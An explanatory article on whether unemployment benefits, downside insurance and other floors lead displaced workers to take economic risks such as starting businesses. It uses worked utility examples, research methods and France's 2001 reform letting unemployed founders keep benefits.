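# Do income and insurance floors make people take more economic risks when jobs are disrupted?

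## What counts as a floor, and how its effect on risk-taking is measured

A worker who loses a job can take the first safe offer, hold out for a better one, retrain or start a business. The last three mean giving up income now for a chance of more later, and each can fail. The better offer may never come, no employer may want the new skill, and the business may close. In 2025, 77.9 percent of new American establishments with employees were still open after a year, according to Fairlie's *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2026). In the 2024 Global Entrepreneurship Monitor (GEM), which surveys adults in about fifty economies each year, 49 percent of respondents agreed that they would not start a business for fear it might fail, up from 44 percent in 2019, according to the Enterprise Research Centre's *Entrepreneurship Fear of Failure on the Rise*.

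Most rich countries guarantee something to workers whose jobs are disrupted, whether unemployment benefits, health cover or a minimum income. Economists have two rival predictions about the effect. The guarantee may free people to take risks, because they lose less if they fail, or it may let them stay idle. Economists call the second effect moral hazard, the tendency to take less care or make less effort because someone else bears part of the loss. In *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) cite a large literature on how unemployment benefits lengthen unemployment. They add that benefits can also keep people from founding firms if founders have to give up the benefits.

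Both predictions can be right, each for different people, and some outcomes fit either one. A longer spell without work may be idleness or a patient search that ends in a better job. Researchers cannot tell which from the length of the spell alone, so they also need to know what people did next and how it turned out.

### Types of floor

An income floor is a minimum income that a person is guaranteed, either in all circumstances or only when their other income falls below a set level. An insurance floor protects against one specific loss, such as a medical bill, a lost job or a failed business. The first two rows of the table are income floors, and the rest are insurance floors.

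| Floor | What triggers payment | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cash | Nothing: everyone in the scheme receives it | The end of the scheme, if it has one |
| Minimum-income benefit | Income below a set level | Rising income |
| Unemployment benefits | Loss of a job | A new job, a time limit and, under some rules, starting a business |
| Health cover | Illness or injury | Leaving the employer, if the cover comes with a job; a change in age or income under some public schemes |
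| Reserved job | The worker's return from leave | The last day of the permitted leave |
| Wage insurance | A new job that pays less than the lost one | A time limit |
| Downside insurance for founders | Business failure or low business income | A time limit, or business income above the guaranteed level |

The last column matters as much as the generosity of the payment. Until a reform that took effect in 2001, unemployed French workers who started a business lost their remaining benefits, even if the business then failed. The benefit therefore protected people while they looked for a job but penalized them for starting a business. The reform let founders keep their remaining rights for up to three years and topped up low business income to the level of the benefit. This is downside insurance, which pays only if a venture goes badly and leaves the gains from success untouched. Much like the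 old French rule, American health insurance that comes with a job ends when the worker leaves. Two countries can spend the same amount per unemployed person and still have opposite effects on risk-taking, depending on which choices end the payment.

### What researchers count as taking a risk

Researchers usually measure risk-taking by entry into self-employment, which means working for oneself, with or without employees. They use this measure mainly because household surveys and business registers already record it, but its several versions produce very different numbers.

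Fairlie counts adults aged 20 to 64 who own no business in one month and work at least 15 hours a week in their own business the next. In 2025 that was 0.36 percent of adults without a business in an average month; the annual rate is about six to eight times higher, or between 2 and 3 percent. GEM's measure is far broader because it includes people who are still setting up a business as well as owners of young firms. Babson College (2026), which runs the American part of the survey, reports that 18.5 percent of US adults fall into this group. Hombert and colleagues count everyone in France who registers a legal structure for a business, which French law requires for even the smallest paid activity. NORC (2025), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed intentions instead, and found that the share of Americans considering a business fell from about 17 percent in 2022 to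 14 percent in 2025. Fairlie's rate of actual entry barely changed over those years, from 0.37 to 0.36 percent a month.

A deeper problem is that self-employment covers very different kinds of work. The economist Edward Glaeser complained that it makes "little distinction between Michael Bloomberg and a hot dog vendor". *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) starts from this remark and divides self-employed Americans by whether their businesses are incorporated. An incorporated business is legally separate from its owner, who is not normally liable for its debts, and this protection is worth most to people who plan large and risky investments. In a survey that followed Americans from their youth into their fifties, the median incorporated owner earned about 50 percent more per hour than the median employee, and the median unincorporated owner earned about 15 percent less. Incorporated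 businesses had an average of 23 employees in the owner's first full-time year, and unincorporated businesses had two. The medians were much lower, at two employees for incorporated businesses and none for unincorporated ones.

Few businesses in their data switched between incorporated and unincorporated status, which suggests that owners choose the legal form at the start to suit the business they have in mind. Incorporation is therefore a reasonable marker of ambition. But a study that counted only incorporated firms would miss much of how people who have just lost a job respond to a floor, because unemployed founders in France tended to start as sole proprietors or without employees.

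Some self-employment is also effectively wage work. Truck drivers and carpenters make up a good part of the unincorporated self-employed in the United States. A driver who works for a single company, on its schedule and at its rates, may count as self-employed while having little of an owner's freedom. The company has shifted risk onto the driver, who bears more of it than an employee would but gains little economic agency (the practical power to choose and pursue productive projects) in return.

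Researchers therefore also measure hiring, leaving a job, and taking a less certain job. Hiring shows that a founder has committed money to wages. Leaving a job shows that a worker was willing to give up something certain, though some leavers are retiring or returning to full-time care at home. Taking a less certain job, such as one at a young firm or on commission, is closest to what people usually mean by risk-taking. It is also the hardest to observe, because most records contain the wage a person received but not the range they might have received.

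### Necessity and opportunity

Some people start businesses because they lack a job (necessity entrepreneurship), and others to pursue a chance of gain (opportunity entrepreneurship). For years GEM asked founders which of the two applied. A more recent version of the survey includes the motive "to earn a living because jobs are scarce". *Yrittäjyys ei aina ala mahdollisuudesta*, an article from SeAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, cautions that not everyone who agrees with this motive was forced into business or started one unwillingly.

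Fairlie and Fossen (2019), in *Defining Opportunity versus Necessity Entrepreneurship*, distrust such questions, partly because founders' answers may depend on how the business is going. They instead classify founders by what they were doing just before they started. Founders who were unemployed count as necessity entrepreneurs, and those who had a job, were in school, or were not looking for work count as opportunity entrepreneurs. By this definition, about 80 percent of new entrepreneurs in the United States and 90 percent in Germany are opportunity entrepreneurs.

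Separating opportunity entry from necessity entry can reveal differences that the total rate doesn't show. Eastern and western Germany have almost the same overall rate, but the necessity rate is twice as high in the east. In the United States, monthly entry rose from 0.31 percent in 2019 to 0.38 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, while the opportunity share fell from 86.9 to 69.8 percent. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives an opportunity rate of about 0.27 percent in both, so practically all of the increase came from people who had been unemployed.

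However, Fairlie and Fossen's definition can be misleading in research on floors, because it counts everyone who starts a business while drawing unemployment benefits as a necessity entrepreneur, even someone who turned down two job offers to do it. If a reform helped unemployed people act on good ideas, the measured share of necessity entrepreneurs would rise, which could be mistaken for a decline in the quality of new businesses. Fairlie and Fossen accept that some unemployed people find excellent opportunities. A better test of quality is whether the new firms survive, grow and hire.

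### How researchers isolate the effect of a floor

Comparing people who have a floor with people who do not is rarely informative. Workers with generous unemployment benefits have usually had long, steady careers, and they may differ in savings, skill and taste for risk from workers who have none. A randomised trial would remove such differences, but governments seldom assign national insurance at random. Most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or event affects some people but not others for reasons unrelated to their choices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) lists typical sources: a policy that changes in only some regions, a cutoff for university admission, and an income threshold in a benefit system.

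Suppose an employment office can afford to offer a guarantee against business failure to half of 2,000 laid-off workers, and picks those with odd file numbers. Of the 1,000 people offered the guarantee, 60 start a business, compared with 45 of the other 1,000. File numbers have nothing to do with talent or courage, so the offer probably accounts for the 15 extra businesses. If only 500 people sign up, and the offer makes no difference to those who don't, then all 15 extra businesses come from those 500. The effect among them is 3 in 100, rather than the 1.5 in 100 across everyone offered the guarantee. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed that this calculation holds only for people whose behaviour the offer changed, so it can't be used to estimate how the guarantee would affect people who would never sign up for it.

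**Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose region A starts letting founders keep their unemployment benefits and region B does not. The number of people starting a business, per 1,000 unemployed, goes from 20 in the year before the change to 35 in the year after in A, and from 30 to 36 in B. The number rose by 15 in A and 6 in B, so the estimated effect is 9 extra founders per 1,000. David Card and Alan Krueger used this method in the early 1990s to compare fast-food jobs in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with those in neighboring Pennsylvania, which had not.

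The two regions need not start from the same level, but the method assumes that A would also have gained 6 per 1,000 without the reform. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) stresses that trends can run parallel before a reform and diverge afterwards for some other reason. The estimate also depends on the scale. If B's rise from 30 to 36 is treated as growth of 20 percent, the same growth would have taken A from 20 to 24, and the estimated effect becomes 11 instead of 9. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, point out that there is usually no logical reason to prefer one scale. They also argue that difference-in-differences does not deserve the trust people place in natural experiments, since the method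 does not require that chance decided who was affected. That seems right as a warning against trusting a study for its label, since its credibility depends on the particular reasons for thinking that the two groups would have moved together.

A more technical problem arises when a reform reaches different places in different years, as American state laws often do. The standard regression can then produce a negative estimate even if the reform helped everyone. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 such analyses from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The estimate changed sign in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, but only 3 to 4 percent had both a sign change and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. This problem therefore affects older studies less than many economists had feared, though Hull did not test whether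 the trends in those studies were parallel.

**Regression discontinuity** compares people just on either side of a cutoff. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) describes a set-up in which everyone has a score, such as age or income, and only those above a known value get the treatment. Suppose a country pays a second year of unemployment benefits to anyone who is at least 50 when laid off. Suppose also that 24 of every 1,000 people laid off in the three months before their fiftieth birthday start a business within two years, compared with 30 of every 1,000 laid off in the three months after it. The estimated effect is 6 per 1,000. The comparison is persuasive because the exact layoff date is largely a matter of luck, and a slightly different date would have put many of these people on the other side of the cutoff.

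Comparing workers just under 50 with those just over 50 fails if employers delay layoffs until workers qualify, or if another rule, such as one on early pensions, also changes at 50. Including a wider range of ages adds more people, but they are less alike. The result applies to people of about 50, and people of 25 may respond quite differently.

### Percent and percentage points

If 2 percent of unemployed people start a business in one year and 3 percent in the next, the rate has risen by one percentage point, or 50 percent of its starting level. Because few people start a business in any given month, a large percentage change can involve very few people. The American monthly rate of starting a business was about 16 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, but it rose only from 0.31 to 0.36 percent. That is 0.05 percentage points, or one additional founder a month for every 2,000 adults without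 a business.

Which group shows the larger rise can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in percent. Between 2019 and 2025, the monthly rate rose from 0.23 to 0.28 percent among American women and from 0.38 to 0.44 percent among men. The rise was larger for men in percentage points (0.06 against 0.05) but larger for women in percent (about 22 against 16).

Percentage points can also describe a gap between two growth rates. Hombert and colleagues' main estimate for France is that, after the reform, growth in new firm registrations was 14 percentage points higher in the industries most exposed to it than in the least exposed. For example, if registrations had grown by 10 percent in the least exposed industries, they would have grown by 24 percent in the most exposed. The estimate does not mean that 14 in every 100 unemployed people started a firm.

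## How a floor changes the decision to take a risk

A floor can make a risky choice more attractive by limiting the loss if a venture fails, supplying the cash to start one, removing a penalty for leaving a job, or making people richer and so less cautious. One policy may do several of these, and the mix affects who responds and how well their ventures turn out.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

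Economists usually analyse such choices with expected utility theory, which assumes that each possible income gives a person some utility and that the person picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Most people are risk-averse, meaning that a loss hurts them more than a gain of the same size helps, so they value a gamble at less than its average payout. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed income that a person would like exactly as much as the gamble.

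The examples below use logarithmic utility, under which doubling an income adds the same utility whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 60 to 120. The certainty equivalent of two equally likely incomes is then the square root of their product.

*A General Equilibrium Entrepreneurial Theory of Firm Formation Based on Risk Aversion* (Kihlstrom and Laffont, 1979) explains who starts firms by differences in risk aversion. Everyone in its model can either run a firm, whose income depends partly on luck, or work for a fixed wage. More risk-averse people will accept a lower wage rather than run a firm, so the less risk-averse become entrepreneurs and employ the rest. *The Impact of Entrepreneurial Risk Aversion on Wages in General Equilibrium* (Feng and Rauch, 2015) proves that if everyone in this model becomes more risk-averse, the market wage falls, because more people want jobs and entrepreneurs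 hire fewer workers. A floor that made people more willing to run firms should have roughly the opposite effect.

In a later version, *A Competitive Entrepreneurial Model of a Stock Market* (Kihlstrom and Laffont, 1982), entrepreneurs can share their risks by selling shares. Someone who opens a repair shop after losing a job can't do that, so the 1979 model describes their situation better.

The evidence that risk aversion determines who becomes an entrepreneur is mixed at best. In field experiments in Denmark, di Girolamo (2014) found no sign that small-business owners were more or less risk-averse than the general population, but they were more optimistic about their chances of winning the top prize in a lottery. Insurance could still lead more people to start businesses as long as potential founders dislike risk, but some of them may overestimate their chances.

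### Insurance against failure

Suppose an unemployed person with logarithmic utility receives a benefit of 60 and could start a business that is equally likely to earn 120 or 10, an average of 65. If starting the business ends the benefit, the person values the business the same as a guaranteed 34.6, the square root of 120 times 10. That is less than 60, so the person stays on the benefit even though the business pays more on average.

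If the state tops up a failed founder's income to 60, the possible incomes become 120 and 60, the certainty equivalent rises to 84.9, and the person starts the business. The top-up costs the state 50 half the time, or 25 on average. Suppose the state instead pays the person a grant of 25 whether or not they start the business, and starting it still ends the benefit. The certainty equivalent of the business is then 71.2, compared with 85 for staying on the benefit, so the person still doesn't start it. The top-up is more effective because the founder gets it only after a failure, when the money is worth most to them, and because it doesn't raise the income from staying unemployed.

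The state could also make the whole benefit of 60 unconditional. A founder would then have either 180 or 70, which is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 112.2, and would start the business. This costs more because the state also pays founders who succeed.

Without any insurance, this person would need a 72 percent chance of success before giving up the benefit, even though the business pays more than 60 on average once the chance exceeds about 45 percent. The case for downside insurance depends on ventures whose chance of success is between these two figures, because they pay off on average but are too risky for someone with no other income.

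The idea that the state can encourage risk-taking by sharing the risk comes from research on taxes. Domar and Musgrave (1944), in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, studied a tax with full loss offset, under which the state takes a share of an investor's gains and bears the same share of the losses. Suppose an investor puts 100 into an asset that will either gain 30 or lose 20. A 50 percent tax reduces the gain to 15 and the loss to 10. If the investor puts in 200 instead, the gain and loss return to 30 and 20. The investor then bears the same risk as before the tax, but the total risk, including the state's share, has doubled.

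Brooks (2013), in *Taxation, Risk, and Portfolio Choice*, doubts that investors would go so far. A tax leaves them poorer and therefore more cautious, and they care about the possible loss as well as the spread of returns. Martin Feldstein and Joseph Stiglitz concluded in 1969 that a tax could either increase or reduce risk-taking.

Sinn (1996), in *Social Insurance, Incentives and Risk Taking*, replied that this ambiguity arises only if taxpayers get nothing back. A welfare state returns the money as benefits and public services. In Sinn's model, this narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes but leaves people's average income the same if they don't change their behaviour. They respond by taking more risks, which raises their average income. Sinn meant career risks as much as investment risks. With a safety net, people can change jobs, move, train for an uncertain occupation or open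 a business.

Private insurers can't easily offer the same protection. Sinn points out that by the time people are old enough to sign a contract, they already know a lot about their own prospects. If insurers know less, the people most likely to fail are the most eager to buy cover, so the price rises and others drop out. A public scheme can avoid this by requiring everyone to take part.

### Cash and the liquidity constraint

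Someone faces a liquidity constraint when they can't pay for a worthwhile project because they have no cash and can't borrow. The business in the example above needed no money to start. If it required tools costing 20, a promise to top up the founder's income after a failure would not pay for them, although a bank might accept the promise as security for a loan. A grant of 25 would cover the tools but would not top up the founder's income if the business failed, so some people would need both the grant and the promise.

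Evans and Jovanovic (1989) connect this constraint to an old dispute over who bears the risk of a new business. The economist Frank Knight thought bearing risk was an essential part of being an entrepreneur, whereas Joseph Schumpeter assigned the risk to the people who provide the capital. If Schumpeter is right, good ideas can find backers and a founder's own savings matter little. But if founders have to put up their own money, as Knight supposed, a lack of savings can stop even a confident person with a good idea.

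For unemployment benefits, Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, showed how to separate the effect of cash from that of weaker incentives. An extra dollar of benefit gives an unemployed worker a dollar to live on, and it also reduces the gain from finding a job by a dollar. In Chetty's notation, where *s* is search effort, *b* the benefit, *A* cash in hand and *w* the wage,

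∂s/∂b = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w.

A higher unemployment benefit makes workers search less because it gives them more cash, which reduces the pressure to find a job, and because it reduces how much they gain by taking one. Only the second effect is moral hazard. The cash effect disappears for workers who can borrow or draw on savings to keep up their spending. For those who can't, Chetty regards the slower search it causes as an improvement, because a lack of money had been forcing them to hurry.

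Nearly half of Americans who lose a job report having no liquid wealth at the time. Chetty found that a 10 percent increase in unemployment benefits lengthened unemployment by 7 to 10 percent in groups likely to be short of cash, and by much less in other groups. Chetty also studied severance pay, a lump sum averaging about $4,000 that workers keep even if they find a job, so it provides cash without weakening the incentive to search. Recipients stayed unemployed longer, but only if their households had few assets. Combining the two results, Chetty estimated that about 60 percent of the extra time people spend unemployed because of benefits comes from having more cash, rather than from a weaker incentive to search.

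Chetty's 60 percent estimate is uncertain because employers do not hand out severance pay at random, though the effect remained after controlling for income, job tenure, industry and occupation. Campos, García-Pérez and Reggio (2017), in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and the Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits*, extended the method to Spain, where benefits fall during a spell of unemployment. Both studies concern job search, so the estimate can't be applied to decisions to start a business.

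Cash may also fail to produce new businesses if fear is the main obstacle. *The Microfinance Disappointment* (Khazanov, Moav and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that few poor people took up affordable loans for business, education or health. It explains this by risk aversion alone, in a model where the loan market works perfectly. A loan pays for tools but has to be repaid even if the business fails, so it can increase the borrower's risk.

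### Release from job lock

Job lock means staying in a job only to keep its health insurance. Suppose a risk-averse worker earns 60 in a job with health cover and could earn a steady 70 running a business, with a one in ten chance of a medical bill of 60. Without cover, the worker values the business the same as a guaranteed income of 57.6, and so stays in the job. If the worker can buy cover elsewhere for 6, the average cost of the bills, the business provides a guaranteed 64, and the worker leaves the job.

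The worker in this example pays the full average cost of the insurance, so nobody has subsidized the business. Separating the cover from the job is enough to change the decision. In practice, insurers may refuse people who are already ill or charge them far more, and a reform may then have to subsidize their cover. A right to return to a reserved job removes a similar penalty for leaving, because a worker can try out a business without giving up the job for good.

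### Greater wealth

A given loss usually hurts a richer person less. As Brooks notes, losing $100 is much worse for someone with $500 than for someone with $500,000. An unconditional payment can therefore encourage risk-taking even if the person could already raise cash. But this effect can be weak. In the worked example, the grant would have to exceed 240, or four times the benefit, before the person gave up the benefit to start the business, because the business pays only 5 more than the benefit on average.

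Temporary benefits rarely add much to lifetime earnings, and Chetty treats their effect on lifetime wealth as negligible. The wealth channel matters more for large or permanent payments. These can also make people less willing to work, because extra income is worth less to someone who already has plenty, but work is just as tiring. That applies to running a business as well as holding a job, so in theory greater wealth could raise or lower the number of founders.

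### Moral hazard and poor selection

Insurance also weakens the incentive to work hard at a business. In the worked example, the top-up narrows the gap between success and failure from 110 to 60. Under logarithmic utility, the reward for any effort that raises the chance of success falls by 72 percent.

Taking less care is not always wasteful, however. Sinn describes how Hamburg's merchants paid for convoy ships to protect their fleet from pirates. Once they could buy efficient insurance in the 18th century, they gave up the convoys, and their trade became more profitable. Unemployed people may similarly put their savings to better use instead of holding them back for emergencies. Taking less care is harmful when people skip precautions that would have been worth the effort or expense, because somebody else bears the losses.

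A top-up can also encourage people to start bad businesses. Suppose a business has a 20 percent chance of earning 120 and otherwise earns 10. It earns 32 on average, about half the benefit of 60. If the state tops up failures to 60, the founder values the business as much as a guaranteed 68.9 and therefore starts it. Any chance of success would be enough, since the founder can never end up with less than the benefit.

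The cost of this mistake depends on what the founder would have done otherwise. Someone who would have stayed unemployed produces 32 on average instead of nothing, and the state pays an average of 40 in top-ups instead of 60 in benefits. But the same person would also turn down a job paying 65, because the weak business with top-ups is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 68.9. Average output would then fall by 33. An unconditional payment of 60 avoids this problem because the worker could keep it in the job. They would then have 125 from the job and the payment, while the weak business and the payment would be worth as much to them as a guaranteed 84.6.

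One remedy is to insure only part of the loss. If the state tops up failed founders to 45 instead of 60, the business with an even chance of success is worth 73.5 and the weak one 54.8, so the person starts the first but not the second. Requiring founders to invest some of their own money has a similar effect. So does limiting how long the payments last, because a founder with a weak idea expects to be worse off once they end. Each of these limits also deters some cautious people with good ideas. Sinn found a similar trade-off in taxation, where people take too little risk if they can deduct the full cost of their effort from their taxable income, and too much if they can deduct none of it.

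Insurance's effect on the average quality of founders depends on who would not have started a business without it. In the model of Hombert and colleagues, insurance lowers average quality more when potential founders vary widely in talent. If their talent is similar, it mainly draws in capable people who had been too cautious.

A floor may also change the kind of business people run. Suppose a founder can choose between a safe version that always earns 65 and a risky version that earns 120 or 10 with equal chances. Without a floor, the founder picks the safe version. If a floor tops up low earnings to 60, the risky version is worth 84.9 to the founder, who switches to it even though its average earnings before the top-up are still 65.

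*Risk Taking by Entrepreneurs* (Vereshchagina and Hopenhayn 2009) showed that being able to give up the business can have this effect even without a benefit. The founders in its model have to finance themselves, and they choose among projects that differ in risk but have the same average return. Poorer founders take more risk because success would give them enough money to make the business worthwhile, and they can go back to a job if the project fails. In a numerical example from an early draft (Hopenhayn and Vereshchagina 2003), the poorest founders chose projects that failed 45 percent of the time. Without the option of a job, they would have needed an extra return of 37 percent to accept that much risk.

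In this model, the extra risk benefits founders but doesn't make their projects more productive on average. Choi (2018) adapted the model so that founders take gambles that affect their firm's productivity. A successful gamble makes the firm more productive and helps it grow, while a failed one does lasting damage and may force it to close. In that case, a few very successful firms may account for much of a floor's value, which would be hard to judge from the typical new firm.

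### Telling the channels apart

The four channels predict different responses:

| Channel | Who should respond most | What should change their choice | What should have little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance against failure | People with uncertain prospects and little to fall back on | A promise to pay only if the venture fails | The same average sum paid to everyone |
| Liquidity | People who can't save or borrow enough to start | Cash or a loan at the outset | Money that arrives only after a failure |
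| Job lock | Employees with high medical costs and no other source of cover | Health cover that continues after they leave, even at full cost | More generous cover that still ends with the job |
| Wealth | People who receive large, lasting payments | The total value of the payments | Small or temporary payments |

People with few savings are more likely to lack start-up money and have less to fall back on if they fail. If poorer people respond more to a floor, the reason could therefore be either insurance or access to cash. The timing of payments is better evidence of which one matters. If people start businesses after a promise that pays nothing in advance, insurance is the likelier reason, provided banks don't lend against the promise. If they respond just as much to a loan they must repay whatever happens, the obstacle was probably a lack of cash.

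Researchers can check for moral hazard and poor selection by measuring the survival, growth and hiring of new firms, but a lower survival rate is weak evidence of harm. In the worked example, the loss of the benefit deters everyone whose chance of success is below 72 percent. If insurance led people with a 60 percent chance to start businesses, the survival rate would fall even though their businesses would pay 76 on average, well above the benefit of 60. It would be stronger evidence of harm if the new businesses, including those that fail, earned less on average than their founders could have earned in a job.

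## France's reform letting the unemployed keep benefits while starting a business

French trade unions and employers' organisations jointly run the country's unemployment insurance and renegotiate its rules about every three years. In January 2001 they signed an agreement that created the PARE (*plan d'aide au retour à l'emploi*, or return-to-work assistance plan). Unemployed people got more generous benefits in exchange for closer supervision of their job search, and firms paid lower contributions. The agreement also contained a short clause on starting a business. Hombert, Schoar, Sraer and Thesmar later used it to study downside insurance on a national scale.

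### What changed for founders

Under the old rule, unemployed people who started a business lost their remaining benefits. Unédic's agreement, *Convention du 1er janvier 2001* (2001), let them claim benefits if the business closed within 36 months. The stated aim was to encourage initiative and risk-taking. The clause also covered employees who resigned to start a business, on conditions that a joint committee would set.

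According to Hombert and colleagues, the top-up for founders still in business falls by one euro for each euro of business income. Someone with a benefit of €1,200 a month who is sure that a business would earn €1,500 will start it with or without the reform, and gets no top-up. If they are sure it would earn €800, the top-up brings them back to the €1,200 they could have had without working. The reform helps only if they don't know which of these amounts it will earn, because they then keep the €1,500 if the business does well and still get €1,200 if it does badly.

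Hombert and colleagues add that the founder must be risk-averse. The promise is worth something to anyone who is uncertain, but before the reform only risk-averse people were turning down businesses that paid more than the benefit on average. People who don't mind risk would already have started those businesses, so the reform could draw them only into ones that paid less.

The actual rules left founders with more money than a one-for-one top-up would have. Under Unédic's *Accord d'application n° 12 du 27 décembre 2002* (2002), the agency divided a founder's declared income by their former daily wage and withheld that many days of benefit. Suppose someone used to earn €100 a day and has a benefit of €60 a day, or €1,800 for a 30-day month. If their business earns €1,000 that month, the agency withholds ten days of benefit and pays the other twenty, or €1,200. The founder ends up with €2,200,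 compared with €1,800 under a one-for-one top-up. The reform therefore also gave a modest subsidy to people who were sure of earning a little, and some founders may have responded to the subsidy rather than to the insurance.

The top-up also had limits, which the labour ministry set out in 2004 in its reply to *Question écrite n° 25552*, a complaint from Giraud, a member of parliament. People could combine benefits with earnings for at most 18 months, while working no more than 136 hours a month and earning no more than 70 percent of their former pay. The agency postponed the days of benefit it withheld rather than cancelling them. Until the local office knew a founder's income, it assumed a flat €513 a month in the first year. Giraud objected that this shut out people with smaller benefits, such as seasonal workers in the mountains and women who had worked part-time. The ministry conceded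 that the method could be an obstacle, but said offices would recalculate once they knew the real income.

### A model of who responds

Hombert and colleagues built their model to work out how the data would differ depending on whether insurance mainly attracted able but cautious people or weak founders.

Everyone in the model either works for a wage, set at 1, or starts a firm in the one industry they know. With probability 1 − *q*, a founder discovers that there is no market for the idea. By then it is too late to take a job, and the founder lives on a payment *b* from the state. With probability *q* the firm survives and earns a profit *π*, which is higher for more able founders. With logarithmic utility, a person starts a firm if

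*q* log *π* + (1 − *q*) log *b* > log 1.

Suppose that half of all ideas have a market. The condition then becomes *π* > 1/*b*. If failed founders get a quarter of the wage, only people who could earn more than four times the wage start firms. If failed founders get half the wage, the cutoff falls to twice the wage. Each industry therefore has an ability threshold above which people start firms and below which they take jobs. A higher payment to failed founders lowers this threshold.

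How many people this brings in depends on how widely talent varies. The model measures this spread with *φ*, which is close to 1 if ability varies widely and large if most people are alike. If the threshold falls by 10 percent, the number of firms rises by about 13 percent before prices adjust when *φ* is 1.2. When *φ* is 5, it rises by about 69 percent, because far more people are then just below the threshold.

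The new competition then lowers prices, which pushes the threshold back up. If people have similar talent, so many firms enter that the threshold ends up only slightly lower than it was. The average founder is almost as able as before, but existing firms shrink. If talent varies widely, few firms enter and prices hardly move, but the new founders are clearly less able than earlier ones.

| | Selection view: talent varies widely | Experimentation view: talent is similar |
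|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | Rises a little | Rises a lot |
| Average quality of founders | Falls clearly | Falls slightly |
| Existing firms | Hardly affected | Shrink |

On the selection view, people know how good they would be at running a business, so having to bear the risk deters the weaker founders. On the experimentation view, people can't tell in advance whether they will succeed, so the risk deters good and bad founders alike.

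The model leaves out effort, so it can't show whether insured founders work less hard. It also assumes that everyone is equally averse to risk. In a 2014 draft, Hombert and colleagues note that if the most talented people were also the most cautious, insurance would raise the average quality of founders.

### What happened to new firms

Monthly records did not show which new firms unemployed people had started, so Hombert and colleagues compared industries. In a 2002 survey, 70 percent of founders who had been unemployed registered as sole proprietors, compared with 45 percent of those who had been employed. The reform should therefore have had more effect in industries where sole proprietors start most of the firms. The model supports this expectation, because it predicts a larger response where fixed costs are low.

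The researchers ranked 290 industries by the share of sole proprietors among new firms before the reform and divided them into four groups. The share was 72 percent in the most exposed group, which includes taxi drivers, street vendors and personal services, and 11 percent in the least exposed, which includes property developers, film producers and wholesalers. They then compared monthly registrations from 1999 to 2005 using difference-in-differences, with the post-reform period starting in January 2002.

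In the main estimate, registrations grew 14 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. The gap is 12 points in the simplest version of the comparison. For the second most exposed group, it is 8 to 11 points. The extra firms started very small. According to the 2014 draft, the reform had no measurable effect on the number of firms that began with an employee. But two years after creation, the number of firms with at least one employee had also grown 14 points more in the most exposed industries, so some of the tiny firms had hired employees.

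Before the reform, 25 percent of new firms hired someone in their first two years and 16 percent closed. Neither rate got measurably worse in the exposed industries than in the others. A Canadian study of longer job-protected leave similarly found that the additional firms were no less likely to create jobs.

These averages combine founders who started because of the reform with a much larger number who would have started anyway. If the reform raised entry by 14 percent, the additional firms are 14 in every 114, or about one in eight, so any gap between them and the other firms is about eight times the change in the average. On this reasoning, Hombert and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of the additional firms hired someone, compared with 25 percent of the others, and that 10 percent closed within two years, compared with 17 percent.

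The margin of error is also eight times as large. The data are compatible with a 2-point fall in the average hiring rate, which would mean that only about 9 percent of the additional firms hired anyone. The evidence on closures is firmer, and rules out a closure rate among the additional firms more than about 5 points above that of the others. The reform probably did not bring in a large number of founders who quickly failed, but it may have brought in many who never employed anyone else.

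Founders' education did not fall either, though the published paper's test is weak because it compares founders in 1998 with those in the first half of 2002, before the main publicity campaign. The 2014 draft makes a better comparison, between early 2002 and early 2006, and also shows no fall. The share of founders who planned to hire rose by 3.5 percentage points more in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed.

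### How many firms the reform created

New firm registrations rose from about 14,000 a month in early 2003 to about 17,500 by the end of 2004. Hombert and colleagues attribute only about 1,000 of the 3,500 increase to the reform. The 72 industries in the most exposed group averaged 87 new firms a month each, so a 12 percent increase comes to about 750 more firms a month. The second most exposed group adds about 250.

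This figure is cautious because it assumes the reform had no effect in the less exposed half of industries, such as wholesale and film, where unemployed people also start firms, but less often. In the 2014 draft, Hombert and colleagues instead assume that the reform raised the number of new sole proprietors by the same percentage in every industry and had no effect on other firms. This gives a rise of 23 percent, or roughly 1,700 firms a month. The actual rise in sole proprietorships was 44 percent.

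Hombert and colleagues also estimate that unemployed people started about 3,300 more firms a month in 2006 than in 2002, which seems to account for almost the whole increase. They base this on claims for ACCRE, a subsidy that exempts unemployed founders from social contributions in the first year, and on the share of unemployed founders who claimed it. The estimate does not establish that unemployed people started these firms because of the insurance.

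### Was it the insurance?

The reform took effect in July 2001, but the agency let founders combine it with other subsidies only from February 2002, and a large information campaign began only that September. Treating January 2002 as the start therefore counts as post-reform several months when many unemployed people had not heard of the new rights. The estimated effect becomes larger when Hombert and colleagues drop 2002 from the data, which is consistent with the early months diluting it.

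The downturn that began in France in 2002 is unlikely to explain the gap in registrations between the more and less exposed industries. Registrations did fall that year in the less exposed industries. But if this happened because those industries were more sensitive to the economy, the gap should have closed in the recovery, and instead it widened until 2006. Total sales also grew at much the same rate in all four groups.

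Hombert and colleagues also looked directly at founders who had been unemployed. Between 2002 and 2006, registrations grew faster in industries where these founders' share rose more. The link appeared only for those who claimed the ACCRE subsidy. The researchers infer that people who missed this subsidy had probably not heard of the new insurance either. As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis for 1998 to 2002, before most people knew of the reform, and found no link.

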